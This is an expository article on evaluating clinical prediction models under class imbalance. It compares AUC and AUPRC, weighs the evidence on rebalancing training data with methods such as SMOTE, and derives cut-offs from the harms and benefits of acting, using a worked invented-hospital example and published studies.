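Van Calster and colleagues see "no grounds to call AUROC misleading." They think critics of the AUC confuse class imbalance with the harm that different errors do. The AUC measures how well a model separates patients with and without the event, and does so equally well whether the event is rare or common. It does not account for the harm of a missed case or a false alarm, so there is no AUC above which a model becomes useful. They stress that this is equally true when the classes are balanced.

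The measures that critics propose instead of the AUC have their own problems. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) reports that 11 of 22 common measures, including F1 and PPV, change with prevalence even when sensitivity and specificity stay fixed. This makes them a poor basis for comparing models tested in different hospitals.

F1 can also improve when the predicted probabilities get worse. A measure is *proper* if wrong probabilities cannot, on average, score better than the correct ones. Of the 32 measures in *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, F1 is the only one that is neither proper nor clearly focused on either statistical performance or the consequences of decisions. In the Brazilian data, the dialysis model's F1 was 0.44 at a cut-off of 50% and 0.55 at 20%. Inflating the predicted risks so that every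 20% became 50% would raise the F1 at the 50% cut-off to 0.55, even though the model already overestimated risk overall.

The AUPRC avoids the choice of a single cut-off but still depends on prevalence. A perfect ranking scores 1 at any prevalence, while a random one scores about the prevalence itself, or 0.143 at a 6:1 ratio. (Baygin and colleagues note that the average is slightly higher in finite samples. For 700 patients it is about 0.15.) The table below gives results for the invented hospital's model at three ratios, with the same score distributions throughout:

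| Patients without the event for each one with it | AUC | AUPRC | AUPRC of a random score | PPV at 80% sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 80% |
| 6 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 40% |
| 30 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 12% |

*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) reports the same pattern in a constructed example. When prevalence fell from 50% to 5%, the AUC stayed at 0.934, but average precision fell from 0.918 to 0.463.

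Dividing the AUPRC by its random value does not remove the effect of prevalence. In the table, the ratios would be about 1.8, 4.4 and 10, so the same model would appear to improve as the event became rarer. Richardson and colleagues tried subtracting, dividing and rescaling, and none of these removed the effect, because its size depends on the shape of each model's curve.

For users who care only about the top of the list, Richardson and colleagues recommend a partial AUC, which covers the part of the ROC curve with a false positive rate up to a limit such as 10%. It separates classifiers like A and B and does not change with prevalence. Van Calster and colleagues reject partial AUCs too. They see no sound basis for fixing a tolerable false positive rate in advance, because it depends on prevalence and on how many cases the model finds. Their objection is fair for judging whether to use a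 model, but a partial AUC still seems reasonable for comparing two candidates when a hospital already knows roughly how many false alarms its staff can handle.

### Which ranking mistakes count

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, put the two measures into matching formulas:

AUC = 1 − average of FPR(*t*)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × average of [FPR(*t*) / share of all patients scoring above *t*]

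Both averages are over the patients with the event, where *t* is each patient's score and FPR(*t*) is the false positive rate with the cut-off at *t*. When the cut-off is set at each of these patients' scores in turn, the AUC is the average specificity and the AUPRC is the average PPV.

A patient with the event who scores exactly at the invented hospital's cut-off contributes a specificity of 0.80 to the AUC, because the false positive rate there is 0.20. The hospital flags 200 of 700 patients, or 28.6%, so the second formula gives a PPV of 1 − 0.857 × 0.20/0.286, or 0.40, at that cut-off.

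Van Calster and colleagues object that the AUPRC has no clear interpretation. The formula does give it one, as the expected precision when the cut-off is the score of a randomly chosen patient with the event. But this hardly matches a real decision, because no hospital sets its cut-off that way.

Dividing by the share of patients above *t* gives false positives more weight near the top of the list, where that share is small. To show this effect, McDermott and colleagues define a mistake as a patient without the event ranked just above a patient with it. Correcting any such mistake in the invented hospital raises the AUC by 1/60,000, but the gain in AUPRC depends on the mistake's position. If it is in the first two places, the AUPRC rises by 0.005. If it is in places 200 and 201, at the hospital's cut-off, and the patient with the event is the 80th such patient on the list, the gain is 0.00002,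 250 times smaller.

McDermott and colleagues state as a theorem that correcting a higher mistake always raises the AUPRC more than correcting a lower one. This is not always true for average precision as software usually calculates it. For example, if a list begins with ten patients without the event, followed by one with it, one without and one with, correcting the lower of the two mistakes raises average precision slightly more. The pattern is a strong tendency, with exceptions when there are few events near the top of the list.

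From this they conclude that the choice should depend on the model's use, not on class imbalance. They recommend the AUC when nobody yet knows how the model will be used, and when missed cases do great harm, because the mistakes that matter then are cases ranked low on the list. The AUPRC suits tasks where false positives are expensive and fairness between groups is not a concern, such as picking a few molecules for costly laboratory tests. A ward whose staff can answer only a few alerts a day also uses only the top of the list, but a hospital has to treat groups of patients fairly.

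### Groups with different prevalence

Suppose a model scores both older patients, among whom sepsis is common, and younger ones, among whom it is rare. Most of the highest scores will belong to older patients. A developer who picks the version with the best AUPRC will therefore tend to get one that ranks older patients well, even if it ranks younger patients badly. McDermott and colleagues prove a limiting case of this, in which the model is perfectly calibrated for the low-prevalence group. As prevalence in that group approaches zero, the ranking mistake whose correction most improves the AUPRC almost certainly involves only patients in the other group. The theorem does not establish how low the prevalence must be, and few models are perfectly calibrated.

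They tested the idea on artificial data with two groups, one with a prevalence of 5% and the other of 1%, starting from an AUC of about 0.85. In one experiment, they made the single correction that most improved the chosen measure at each of 50 steps. In the other, which is closer to real model development, they shuffled the ranking slightly in 15 random ways at each of 25 steps and kept the version that scored best on the chosen measure. When they selected by AUC, ranking improved in both groups. When they selected by AUPRC, it improved mainly in the high-prevalence group, and in the shuffling experiment it got worse in the low-prevalence group. Each group had only 100 or 200 members, so the low-prevalence group contained about one or two events. The experiments therefore illustrate the mechanism but can't be used to estimate how large the effect would be in a hospital.

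McDermott and colleagues also tested this on real data, with mixed results. They trained many models on four public datasets, covering income, reoffending, law students and intensive care patients, and compared groups by sex and by race. They checked whether models with a high overall AUPRC favoured the high-prevalence group more than models with a high overall AUC did. There was no consistent pattern where the groups had similar prevalence, but where prevalence differed more, a high AUPRC was associated with a larger advantage for the high-prevalence group. Across the eight combinations of dataset and attribute, the difference in prevalence correlated strongly with the size of the effect (0.905), but this is based on only eight points from four datasets, and the effect was mild. The groups also differed in prevalence by much less than the factor of five in the artificial data.

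In the same paper, McDermott and colleagues looked at how the preference for AUPRC had spread. Using a language model, they searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 claiming that AUPRC is better than AUC for unbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim. The most frequent citation was the 2006 paper by Davis and Goadrich, which compares the curves but does not recommend one area over the other.

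### Reading the two numbers together

A model's AUC and AUPRC can be far apart. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Sepsis Watch, a model developed at Duke Health in North Carolina, on 205,005 encounters at four emergency department sites of Summa Health, a community health system. The AUC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960 and the AUPRC from 0.177 to 0.252. They describe the performance as strong and robust.

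The AUC shows that the model ranks encounters well, but not that its alerts would be mostly correct. The AUPRC means that if the cut-off were set at the score of each sepsis case in turn, an average of 18% to 25% of flagged encounters would involve sepsis. Most alerts would therefore be false. At a prevalence of 2%, however, that would be about ten times the proportion expected by chance, so the AUPRC alone does not justify rejecting the model. Readers cannot interpret the differences in AUPRC between the four sites without knowing the prevalence at each.

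As critics point out, a model can have a high AUC even when its alerts are nearly always wrong, and journals and vendors often present a high AUC as if it ruled this out. The AUPRC does reflect the false alarms, but it mixes the quality of the ranking with the prevalence of the event and averages over cut-offs that no hospital would use. The AUC is a better measure of the ranking alone, provided that it is calculated on the kind of patients the hospital will score and that there are enough events.

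Neither measure can show that any particular cut-off is useful. At a 30:1 ratio, the invented hospital's model has an AUC of 0.88 and sets off seven or eight false alarms for each true one at the cut-off in the table. That many false alarms may be acceptable if an alert leads a nurse to recheck blood pressure, but unacceptable if it leads to intravenous antibiotics. Van Calster and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the AUC together with a calibration plot, the distribution of predicted risks in patients with and without the event, and a measure such as net benefit that accounts for the harm of each kind of error.

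## Training on unbalanced data: whether to rebalance it

Much machine-learning software defaults to the 50% cut-off that missed most of the dialysis patients in Brazil. Developers whose models find so few events could lower the cut-off, but many instead rebalance the training data so that it contains equal numbers of patients with and without the event. *Deep Learning for Emergency Department Sustainability*, a paper on predicting return visits, calls a balanced or nearly balanced class distribution "essential" for an effective model.

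People usually rebalance data because a learning method that minimises total errors can do well by ignoring the rare class, just as a hospital can get high accuracy by never alerting. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, reply that this is a fault of accuracy as a measure. If a model's probabilities are right, a hospital can act when the predicted risk reaches 10% instead of 50%, and the imbalance does no harm.

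### Four ways to rebalance

In the invented hospital, *random undersampling* drops 500 of the 600 patients without the event. *Random oversampling* keeps all 600 and copies randomly chosen patients from the 100 with the event until that group also has 600.

*SMOTE*, the synthetic minority over-sampling technique, makes up new patients instead of copying old ones. It takes a patient with the event, finds the five most similar patients who also had it, picks one of the five at random and places a new patient somewhere on the line between the two:

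new patient = patient + λ × (neighbour − patient)

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If the patient is 60 years old with a lactate of 2.0, the neighbour is 70 with a lactate of 4.0 and λ is 0.3, the new patient is 63 with a lactate of 2.6. The software labels this patient as having the event. Yes-or-no facts such as a diagnosis of diabetes need rounding or a special version of the method.

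*Class weights* change the penalty for errors without changing the data. In the invented hospital, each patient with the event would count six times.

SMOTE is widely used. In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) counted 34,416 works citing the 2002 paper that introduced it, as of November 2026. In their random sample of studies that apply resampling, 106 of 289 built a model for a clinical or public-health decision.

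### Why the predicted risks rise

Consider a group of patients who look alike to the model, of whom *e* have the event and *n* do not. The odds of the event in this group are *e*/*n*. Undersampling keeps all *e* patients and, on average, one sixth of the *n*, so the odds in the training data become *e*/(*n*/6), or 6*e*/*n*. Oversampling multiplies *e* by six and leaves *n* alone, which gives the same result. The factor is the same for every such group, however high or low its risk, so a model that fits the rebalanced data perfectly follows a simple rule:

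odds after rebalancing = 6 × odds before

log-odds after rebalancing = log-odds before + ln 6

Counting each event six times in training has the same effect as rebalancing the data from six non-events per event to one. Both multiply the predicted odds by 6, which adds ln 6, or about 1.79, to the log-odds. If the true risk in a group is *q* and the model predicts *p*, the average log loss per patient with this weighting is −[6*q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)]. It is smallest when *p*/(1 − *p*) equals 6*q*/(1 − *q*). In general, rebalancing multiplies the predicted odds by the old ratio of non-events to events divided by the new one, so going from 6:1 to 2:1 would triple them.

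| True risk | Risk after rebalancing from 6:1 to 1:1 |
|---|---|
| 2% | 11% |
| 5% | 24% |
| 14.3% | 50% |
| 30% | 72% |
| 50% | 86% |

After rebalancing, the model predicts a 50% risk for a patient whose actual risk is the hospital's average, one in seven. With the score distributions assumed for the invented hospital, the predicted risks of all 700 patients would add up to about 240 events, when only 100 occur.

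The order of the patients does not change, so neither does the AUC. But at a cut-off of 50%, the original model finds 41 of the 100 events and sets off 17 false alarms, while the rebalanced model finds 80 and sets off 120. Sensitivity nearly doubles, from 41% to 80%, but the original model gives exactly the same 200 alerts at a cut-off of 14.3% (one in seven), because rebalancing turns a predicted risk of 14.3% into one of 50%.

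Rebalancing to 1:1 and keeping the 50% cut-off therefore sets the cut-off at a true risk equal to the prevalence in the original training data. If the event occurred in 2% of patients, staff would act once a patient's true risk reached 2%. That might be sensible if the action is a quick check but far too low if it is an operation, and the developer has chosen the cut-off without considering what the action will be.

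To undo the shift, divide the odds by six. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, give the correction as a formula for probabilities:

corrected risk = π*γ* / (1 − *γ* + π*γ*)

Here *γ* is the rebalanced model's prediction and π is the share of patients without the event that the developer kept. With *γ* = 0.5 and π = 1/6, the corrected risk is one in seven. In a logistic regression, subtracting ln 6 from the constant term makes the same correction.

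### Logistic regression: the ovarian cancer models

The rule gives a number that researchers can check. They fit the following equation to the test patients and estimate *a*:

log-odds of the event = *a* + log-odds of the predicted risk

The number *a* is the *calibration intercept*. It is zero when the predictions are right on average and negative when they are too high. If rebalancing adds 1.79 to the log-odds of an otherwise well-calibrated model, the intercept should be −1.79.

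Van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested this on premenopausal women who had a growth on or near an ovary. They used the woman's age, the size of the growth and the number of small projections inside it to predict whether it was malignant. The training data had 2,695 women, of whom 518 (19.2%) had cancer, and the test data had 674. They fitted two kinds of logistic regression to the original data and to versions rebalanced by undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE.

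The AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 throughout. The calibration intercepts were 0.05 and 0.06 without rebalancing and between −1.32 and −1.50 with rebalancing. The rule gives −1.44, because there were 4.2 women without cancer for each woman with cancer.

At a 50% cut-off, the models trained on the original data had a sensitivity of about 30% and a specificity of 96%. Rebalancing raised sensitivity to 69–75% and lowered specificity to 74–78%. Lowering the original models' cut-off to 19.2% gave results in the same range. Rebalancing also inflated the predicted risks. If doctors had taken these at face value and referred women to a cancer surgeon at a predicted risk of 30% or more, the rebalanced models would have done more harm than referring nobody, by a measure that weighs unnecessary referrals against cancers found.

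Van den Goorbergh and colleagues also simulated 24 situations, 2,000 times each, with the event in 30%, 10% or 1% of patients. Rebalancing never raised the median AUC. At 1%, the intercepts were −4.5 or lower, close to the −4.6 that the rule gives. Undersampling harmed the models when events were few. With 2,500 patients and an event rate of 1%, it left about 25 patients with the event and 25 without, too few for an ordinary regression with 24 predictors to give stable estimates.

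### Machine-learning models

Supporters of rebalancing could argue that methods more flexible than logistic regression need it more. In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) therefore simulated 18 situations and applied six learning methods, including random forests (which average many decision trees), boosted trees and support vector machines (which look for a boundary between the two classes). Two of the six had undersampling built in. The event occurred in 50%, 20% or 2% of patients, depending on the situation.

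In every situation, models trained on the original data were calibrated at least as well as those trained on rebalanced data. The journal version (*Statistics in Medicine*, 2025) concludes that correcting the imbalance "is not always necessary and may even be harmful" when the aim is to estimate individual risks reliably. The two methods with built-in undersampling ranked patients less well than plain logistic regression.

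But the results for ranking were mixed. When the event occurred in 2% of patients, every form of rebalancing raised the AUC of support vector machines and random forests but lowered it for boosted trees. So rebalancing can do more than move the cut-off. The odds rule applies to a model that fits its training data perfectly, but a real learning method may find a different pattern when the class ratio changes.

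### Ten clinical datasets

Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, used patient data instead of simulations. They retrained models on ten clinical datasets totaling 605,842 patients and invited the developers of several published models to retrain their own. Each model was trained separately on the original data and on three versions rebalanced to 1:1, while the test data kept their natural class ratio.

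AUC typically fell by 0.002 with oversampling, 0.004 with undersampling and 0.01 with SMOTE. For four of the models, the table compares the calibration intercepts with the odds rule. Without rebalancing, these models had intercepts between −0.20 and 0.05.

| Task and model | Share with the event | Intercept by the rule | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes in a US survey, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −1.83 | −1.71 | −1.47 |
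| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, boosted trees | 4.0% | −3.18 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |
| Death within 48 hours in intensive care, boosted trees | 4.6% | −3.03 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |

The rule works well for undersampling in all four rows and for every rebalancing method with logistic regression. The diabetes survey has nearly the same imbalance as the invented hospital, with 6.2 people without diabetes for each person with it. Undersampling shifted its predictions by almost exactly the amount in the derivation.

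The rule fails for oversampling and SMOTE in the intensive care model. A flexible model can probably fit a cluster of copies without raising the predicted risk for similar patients, so the copies affect its predictions less than their number suggests. Similarly, Carriero and colleagues found that a random forest trained on copied cases stayed well calibrated at an event rate of 20%. SMOTE also changes the distribution of characteristics among patients with the event, which the derivation does not allow for.

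Applying the reverse formula after rebalancing can overcorrect the odds. For the intensive care model trained on copied cases, the formula would divide the odds by 21, although they were only about 2.5 times too high. The corrected odds would be about eight times too low.

Another dataset probably follows the rule, although it appears not to. Andersen and colleagues give an event rate of 9.6% for weeks with too much time at low blood sugar, which implies an intercept of −2.24, but the boosted trees had intercepts of about −1.0. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Predicting a 9.6% risk for every week would score 0.087 in data with that event rate, but the original model scored 0.138 even though it ranked weeks well and was nearly calibrated. The 9.6% therefore cannot be the event rate in the test data. An intercept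 of −1.0 would fit an event rate of about 27%.

One of the pooled results also needs correcting. In their preprint, Andersen and colleagues reported a change in AUPRC of −0.1 for both undersampling and oversampling, and −0.03 for SMOTE. The abstract of the final article (Koch Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association*, July 2026) still gives a range of −0.10 to −0.03. But in the preprint's results for individual models, the largest loss with any method was 0.08, and the median loss with undersampling or oversampling was 0.01. The −0.10 looks like a misplaced decimal point, and rebalancing lowered the AUPRC only slightly.

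Other large comparisons also found that resampling generally does not improve ranking. Intharah and colleagues describe a study by C. Yang and colleagues, who built 1,566 prediction models on four health databases and found that random resampling generally did not raise the AUC and led to overestimated risks. Their own benchmark compared SMOTE with no resampling across many pairings of a dataset with a learning method. SMOTE did better in 83.5% of the pairings on a measure that combines sensitivity and specificity at the default cut-off, but in only 49.7% on AUC and 34.3% on AUPRC. With random forests and boosted trees, choosing a better cut-off on the training data outperformed SMOTE even on the combined measure. One would expect these results if SMOTE mostly moves the cut-off.

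### The case for rebalancing

Welvaars, Oosterhoff and colleagues (2023) report the largest gains from rebalancing in a clinical study, in *Implications of resampling data to address the class imbalance problem (IRCIP)*. They predicted unplanned readmission within 30 days for 7,570 urology patients at an Amsterdam hospital, 10% of whom were readmitted. For a random forest, the AUC rose from 0.82 to 0.93 with SMOTE and to 0.96 with ADASYN, a related method that also creates synthetic patients. Welvaars and colleagues acknowledge that the rebalanced models overestimated risk, but argue that such models can still be useful when a hospital mainly wants to separate low-risk from high-risk patients.

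That would be a good argument if the gains were real, but the published figures give reason to doubt that they are. Plain undersampling, which creates no synthetic patients, raised the forest's AUC only from 0.82 to 0.83. Welvaars and colleagues set aside a test set and resampled only the training set, but they also say they calculated performance by fivefold cross-validation within each resampled dataset. If the testing folds contained synthetic patients, many of these would lie between real patients the model had already seen, making them easy to recognise.

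The PPVs also suggest that the researchers measured them on balanced data. After undersampling, the random forest had a sensitivity of 73% and a PPV of 74%. In balanced data, that means a specificity of about 74%, which fits an AUC of 0.83. In data with a readmission rate of 10%, it would require a specificity of 97%, which is hard to reconcile with that AUC. With the same sensitivity and a specificity of 74%, the PPV among the hospital's real patients would be about 24%.

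This mistake is common. Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of studies that use resampling do it before splitting the data into training and test sets. They also describe a review that found more than 20 studies with nearly perfect results for predicting preterm birth. When the reviewers split the data before resampling, the results got much worse.

Andersen and colleagues used intensive care data to predict whether a patient's next blood glucose reading would be too low, which happened in 1.85% of 3.7 million readings. Undersampling raised the AUC of a random forest from 0.88 to 0.91, the only clear gain in AUC in the study. Andersen and colleagues suggest that undersampling made common patterns less dominant and so changed how the trees split the data.

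Despite this gain, two other measures got worse. The AUPRC fell from 0.22 to 0.19, so the model did worse among the readings it ranked highest, which are the ones an alert system would use. The Brier score rose from 0.016 to 0.118, more than six times the score from giving every reading the average risk. The original forest was also a weak baseline. Its *calibration slope*, which is 1 when predictions are spread out correctly and lower when they are too extreme, was only 0.11. A better-tuned forest might have matched the gain without dropping any data.

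Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Imbalance Handling Methods in Biomedical Binary Classification*, chose the best cut-off for each model separately. This made their comparison fairer than most, because rebalancing could not improve results simply by moving the cut-off. For predicting death in intensive care with logistic regression, every rebalancing method lowered F1. For a random forest, class weights raised F1 from 0.755 to 0.770. For finding sentences about drug side effects with BERT, a neural network for text, duplicating examples of the rarer class raised F1 from 0.743 to 0.780. Undersampling and SMOTE mostly made models worse.

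Chen and colleagues recommend oversampling and class weights for complex models, but their evidence is thin. The random forest's AUC was 0.977 with and without class weights, and its AUPRC barely changed, so the gain in F1 may only reflect where each cut-off fell. The gain for BERT was about the size of the variation between repeated runs, and its AUC fell from 0.970 to 0.953. They did not report calibration. Still, the result for text is a reason not to extend the findings on tabular patient data to every kind of model.

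The evidence for rebalancing is better with older and simpler methods. Intharah and colleagues describe a benchmark by Kovács of 104 datasets, in which SMOTE raised the average AUC of a decision tree from 0.812 to 0.881 and that of a support vector machine from 0.857 to 0.900. The benchmark did not include strong methods such as boosted trees, for which later studies mostly find no gain. A developer who sees a large improvement from SMOTE should probably try a better learning method before adopting it.

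The most practical argument for undersampling is that it saves computing time. Phelps and colleagues point out that complex models can take very long to fit to millions of records, and undersampling shrinks the data without losing any events. The glucose data contain about 68,000 low readings, so a 1:1 training set would have about 135,000 readings, 27 times fewer than the original. With so many events left, the loss of information may be small. In a dataset with 100 events, undersampling saves almost no time and discards most of the patients.

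### Restoring the risks after rebalancing

A developer who has undersampled for speed can often recover good probabilities by correcting the model's predictions. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction* (Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues, 2024) derives how risk in a randomly resampled dataset relates to risk in the original, and uses this relationship in a *plug-in estimator* that corrects the predictions. In tests with logistic regression and tree-based models, on simulated data and data from the International Stroke Trial, the uncorrected predictions were very badly calibrated. The corrected ones were generally better calibrated and had the same AUC.

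A fixed correction removes the shift that the change in class ratio should have caused, but not the model's other errors, and it can overcorrect, as the intensive care example shows. It is safer to *recalibrate*, which means fitting a small second model on patients at their natural class ratio to turn the first model's predictions into risks. This takes little computation even for millions of patients, because the second model has only one input.

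Platt scaling, a popular choice for the second model, fits a logistic regression with the first model's predicted probability as its input. Phelps and colleagues prove that this cannot correct a model that fits the undersampled data perfectly, because the true correction is a constant shift in the log-odds, which a linear function of the probability cannot reproduce. Using the log-odds as the input solves that problem. For models that also have other errors, they recommend replacing the linear function with a flexible curve.

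Recalibration has limits too. Carriero and colleagues adjusted only the intercept, which corrected the average predicted risk but did not fix predictions that were too extreme. After recalibration, models trained on rebalanced data were better calibrated than those trained on the original data in very few cases, all of them support vector machines or random forests, so for other methods the extra work brought no gain.

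### When rebalancing is defensible

A hospital that wants a risk estimate for each patient should start with the original data, a strong learning method and a cut-off based on the harms of acting and not acting. Rebalancing is defensible when the full dataset is too large to train on, or when it improves how well the model ranks patients in held-out data that has not been resampled. It also does little harm if the ranking is no worse and staff never see a probability, for example when they see a score from 0 to 100 and the hospital sets the cut-off using its own patients' data.

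The developer has to split the data first and resample only the training part, including within each round of cross-validation. The test patients must keep their natural ratio, or the measured PPV will not reflect the PPV in practice. The rebalanced model should be compared with the same model trained without rebalancing, at a cut-off that gives the same number of alerts. Otherwise a change in cut-off will look like an improvement in the model. If anyone will read the output as a risk, the developer then has to recalibrate the model and check it with a calibration plot from patients not used to fit the recalibration. The model may need further adjustment at a hospital with a different prevalence.

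SMOTE also carries a privacy risk. Each synthetic patient lies on a line between two real ones, and Intharah and colleagues describe an attack, developed by Ganev and colleagues, that uses these lines to reconstruct the real records. Given only a synthetic dataset, the attack recovered on average 85% of the real patient records in the rarer class, so a hospital should not treat such data as anonymous.

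Under TRIPOD+AI, the reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, researchers who rebalance their data should explain why and how, and report any recalibration. Most studies report much less than this. Of 110 applications of resampling that Intharah and colleagues read in full, from medicine and other fields, 55 included the same model without resampling, 9 tried class weights or a different cut-off, and 2 checked calibration.

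## Choosing the cut-off

The invented hospital can move its cut-off without changing the model or its AUC of 0.88. The table shows the results at three cut-offs for the same 700 patients.

| Cut-off | Events found (of 100) | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 17 | 41% | 97% | 71% | 89% |
| One in seven (14.3%) | 80 | 120 | 80% | 80% | 40% | 80% |
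| 5% | 94 | 263 | 94% | 56% | 26% | 62% |

PPV and accuracy are best at a cut-off of 50% and sensitivity is best at 5%, so the choice can't be based on these measures alone. Lowering the cut-off from 50% to one in seven finds 39 more events and adds 103 false alarms, or 2.6 for each extra event. Lowering it again to 5% finds another 14 events and adds 143 false alarms, or about 10 for each extra event. Whether the second reduction is worthwhile depends on what staff do when they get an alert.

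### Weighing harms against benefits

Let *B* be the benefit of acting on a patient who has the event, compared with not acting, and let *H* be the harm of acting on a patient who does not. If a patient's risk is *p*, acting brings the benefit with probability *p* and the harm with probability 1 − *p*. It is the better choice on average when

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*

which is the same as

*p*/(1 − *p*) > *H*/*B*

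The hospital should act when the odds of the event exceed the harm of a needless action (*H*) divided by the benefit of a needed one (*B*). As a probability, the cut-off is *H*/(*H* + *B*), which does not include prevalence. If a needed action does nine times as much good as a needless one does harm, the cut-off is 1/10.

*B* measures how much the action helps, not how bad the event is, so it is easy to overestimate. Suppose an event does 100 units of harm, treatment prevents a fifth of that, and needless treatment does 2 units of harm. The cut-off is then 2/(2 + 20), or 9%. Someone who used the full 100 units as the benefit would set the cut-off at 2% and treat many patients who could expect more harm than good.

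In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) apply the rule to ADNEX, a model that uses age, a blood marker and ultrasound findings to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They score each outcome by the percentage of women who die or suffer severe illness, which is 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a cancer that doctors find and treat, 5 for a needless operation and 0 for a benign tumour left alone. The benefit of a needed operation is 95 − 15, or 80, and the harm of a needless one is 5, so the cut-off is 5/(80 + 5), or 6%. If the harm of a needless operation were 10, the cut-off would be 11%.

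The usual recommended cut-off for ADNEX is somewhat higher. According to Van Calster and colleagues, surgeons choosing between advanced and conservative surgery often use 10%, which means accepting up to nine false positives per true positive. When the developers discussed the cut-off with clinicians from different countries, the answers ranged from 5% to 40%. A 5% cut-off means accepting up to 19 unnecessary advanced operations to treat one cancer properly, and a 40% cut-off means accepting up to three for every two cancers.

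The nine-to-one ratio applies to a woman whose risk is exactly 10%, not to the average woman above the cut-off. When Wynants and colleagues tested ADNEX in data where 41% of women had cancer, the PPV at a 10% cut-off was 69%, or fewer than one false positive for every two true positives. A hospital aiming for an average of nine false positives per true positive could not reach it in those data even by operating on every woman.

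### The 50% default

Acting at a risk of 50% or more is correct when *H* equals *B*. For a calibrated model, this cut-off also gives the fewest total errors, so it has the highest accuracy in the table.

Karahan, Özdemir and Kına (2026), in *Integrated nutritional–inflammatory and frailty-based model for mortality risk stratification following hip fracture*, show how badly the default can suit a clinical task. They studied 517 patients aged 65 or over who had surgery for a broken hip, of whom 149 (28.8%) died within a year. At a 50% cut-off, their fullest model flagged only 19 of the patients who died, a sensitivity of 12.8%, along with 18 who survived. At 34%, it flagged 77 of those who died, or 51.7%, and 92 who survived. (Their table of cut-offs gives 49.7%, a difference of three deaths.)

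The model was weak, with an AUC of 0.68, but the main reason for the 12.8% is that few patients reached a predicted risk of 50%, as with the dialysis model in Brazil. Karahan and colleagues suggest responding to a high risk with nutritional supplements, more physiotherapy or closer monitoring. A needless supplement seems unlikely to do as much harm as a needed one does good.

The study used a 34% cut-off because it gave the highest Youden index. As a trade-off between harms and benefits, this means accepting about two needless responses for each needed one, which also seems strict for a supplement. A 20% cut-off would have flagged 85% of those who died, but also 64% of those who survived. The study did not test whether any of these measures prevents deaths. If none does, the benefit is zero and no cut-off is worth using.

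The formula also depends on calibration. In the ADNEX data, the cut-off with the fewest errors was 31%, not 50%. The published sensitivities and specificities imply that roughly 60% of the women with predicted risks between 31% and 50% had cancer, so the model underestimated risk in that range. A hospital should check that predicted and observed risks agree near the cut-off it plans to use.

### The Youden index

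Many clinical studies choose the cut-off that maximises the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. In the invented hospital, the index is 0.38 at a cut-off of 50%, 0.60 at one in seven and 0.50 at 5%. For any calibrated model, the index is highest when the cut-off equals the prevalence.

To see why, suppose a hospital has *N* patients and a prevalence of π, and lowers the cut-off just enough to flag one more patient, whose risk is *p*. On average, this adds *p* true positives. Since there are *N*π events, sensitivity rises by *p*/(*N*π). It also adds 1 − *p* false alarms, so specificity falls by (1 − *p*)/(*N*(1 − π)). The index goes up if

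*p*/π > (1 − *p*)/(1 − π)

which is true exactly when *p* is greater than π. The hospital therefore gains by flagging every patient whose risk is above the prevalence and loses by flagging anyone below it. Rebalancing the training data to 1:1 and keeping the 50% default leads to the same place.

When non-events outnumber events 6:1, a cut-off at the prevalence is right only if one missed event is as bad as six false alarms. Because this cut-off ignores the disease and the treatment, a hospital using it would weigh missed events against false alarms in the same way for an alert that prompts a phone call and one that prompts chemotherapy, provided the two events were equally common.

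W. J. Youden wrote in 1950 that the index treats false positives and false negatives as equally undesirable, and researchers still repeat this. *Context‐Specific Montreal Cognitive Assessment Cutoffs for Cognitive Impairment in Parkinson's Disease*, for example, says the index gives equal weight to both errors. This is true of the two error rates, but Smits (2010) shows in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* that it is true of the numbers of patients only when half of them have the event. At a prevalence of 25%, a missed case carries as much weight as three false alarms, and at 75% the ratio is reversed. Smits points out that an oncologist using the index for lung cancer would have to care more about a missed cancer in a woman than in a man, because the disease is less common in women.

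Smits objects only to using the index by default. The index gives a low cut-off when a disease is rare, which makes sense if a positive result only sends someone to see a doctor. It gives a high cut-off when a disease is common, which may also be sensible if a positive result leads to an invasive procedure.

Smits reports that the odds ratio was an even more popular measure for setting cut-offs. It is the odds of an alert among patients with the event divided by the odds among those without it. It is a worse guide because it rises as the cut-off nears either extreme, so maximising it would lead the invented hospital to flag almost nobody or almost everybody. The hospital's odds ratio is about 24 at a 50% cut-off, 16 at one in seven and 19 at 5%.

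### F1 and a required sensitivity

F1 can be written as twice the number of true positives divided by the number of alerts plus the number of events. Flagging one more patient with risk *p* adds an average of 2*p* to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if 2*p* is greater than the current F1. For calibrated risks, the cut-off that maximizes F1 is therefore half the highest F1 the model can reach. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved this rule in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, and *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) gives a short derivation.

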